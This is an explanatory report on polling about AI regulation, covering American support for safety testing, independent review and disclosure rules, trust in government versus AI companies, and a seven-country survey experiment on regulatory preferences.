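Using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. Among daily users, 82% told the Rutgers researchers that they understood the basics of AI. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Random guessing would get 50% right on average.

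### Which rules do people want?

Large majorities favour almost every rule pollsters ask about. The table includes results from Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026.

| Rule | Survey | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
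| Independent reviewers examine the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac | 86% | 9% |
| The federal government can block a system found to pose a risk | Verasight | 80% | About 20% |
| Employers disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants | Rutgers | 76% | Under 6% |
| Strict regulation because of AI's risks, not minimal regulation to promote innovation | Rutgers | 59% | 25% prefer minimal |

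Quinnipiac's question is the most useful one for the debate over a pause because it included the possibility that independent standards would slow development. Support for the standards was still almost as high as in Verasight's survey. But the question didn't specify how long the delay might be, and someone who would accept a month might object to five years.

The Rutgers question produced a smaller majority for strict regulation, probably because it offered innovation as a reason to choose minimal regulation. The two questions suggest that Americans will accept slower progress in exchange for safety, but that a sizeable minority worries about overregulation.

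Some of the 89% support that Verasight found is weak. Its questions on these rules apparently offered no neutral option, and more than a third of those who supported each of the two most popular rules did not feel strongly about it. When Verasight asked who should settle disputes over safety and let people say they weren't sure, 35% chose that answer. Still, the majorities are large enough to leave little doubt that most people support these rules.

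The questions also skip the details that lawmakers argue about. Nearly everyone can support blocking a system "found to pose a risk", because the phrase doesn't specify how large the risk must be or who must prove it. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress would have allowed a block only for an imminent disaster, and only with a court's approval. A supporter of Verasight's rule could reasonably think that the draft satisfied the rule or made it useless.

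People are more specific about when AI use should be disclosed. The Rutgers researchers found support for telling people when AI evaluates students (77%), evaluates workers or applicants (76%) or makes decisions about customers (76%). Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 72% consider it extremely or very important that their provider tell them whether AI is used in their care.

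Disclosure is inexpensive and easy to write into law, but it may not give people a choice. According to a Fierce Healthcare headline, 53% of adults feel they have no say when AI is used in their care. A notice on a hospital form wouldn't change that unless the patient could ask for a human instead. The respondents in the Rutgers survey who would bar AI from hiring want much more than disclosure.

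Many people would go further than disclosure for political advertisements that use AI-generated images or audio. In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% wanted the federal government to ban this use, 45% wanted it to require a label, and only 11% wanted no regulation.

People want the government to protect jobs as well as safety. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September survey thought the government should make protecting American workers a priority. Safety standards for frontier models would do little to protect jobs, since a safe model can still replace the people who answer a company's phones. Many people who support "regulating AI" therefore have a main concern that the leading bills barely address.

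### Who should enforce the rules?

More Americans would give the final say on AI safety to the government than to AI companies, although most don't trust the government to regulate AI. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when the two disagree over safety, and 16% chose the companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a Pew survey that February, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it.

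These results are compatible because people can expect the government to do a job badly and still think nobody else should do it. Much of the distrust may also come from people who think the government is doing too little. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. People with that complaint probably wouldn't want companies to decide instead.

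Many people distrust AI companies' motives for proposing rules. In Verasight's survey, 43% of people thought the rules that AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In September, when leaders of AI companies were publicly asking for regulation, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in those leaders.

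Distrust of both sides may explain why more people support independent review (89%) than a federal power to block (80%). But somebody has to choose the reviewers, pay them and act on what they find. The self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's October draft may not be what people had in mind. Pollsters could ask whether people would trust a reviewer hired by the company.

Many people have no opinion on who should judge whether a specific AI model is safe. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine this, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Having no opinion is reasonable in a technical dispute, and it leaves politicians a lot of freedom to decide how enforcement should work.

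### Preferences in seven countries

Most of this evidence is American, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, and was 5.4 in the United States.

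The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, which uses many choices between whole proposals to estimate how much each feature matters to people. Each person chose between two invented proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

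Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This difference of about 12 percentage points was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. Both proposals had the same aim in 43% of the pairs, which pulls the win rates towards 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the one aimed at safety about 60% of the time.

People in the experiment clearly preferred safety, but much less strongly than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9% result suggests. This is partly because they were weighing three features at once. Some also weren't reading carefully, since 39% failed a fairly demanding attention check. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed.

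The effect held in all three fields and was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was so small that it could have been due to chance. Wealthy, educated people in managerial or professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety than others. This matters because most of the people who write AI laws come from that group.

Opinion on who should write the rules varied more. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred governments to technology firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. People's answers everywhere also seem to depend on how AI is used. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI at work, but wanted governments to set the rules for policing and warfare.

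Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten everyone else. Five of the seven publics preferred international rules overall. The exceptions were the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement an international slowdown would need most. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.
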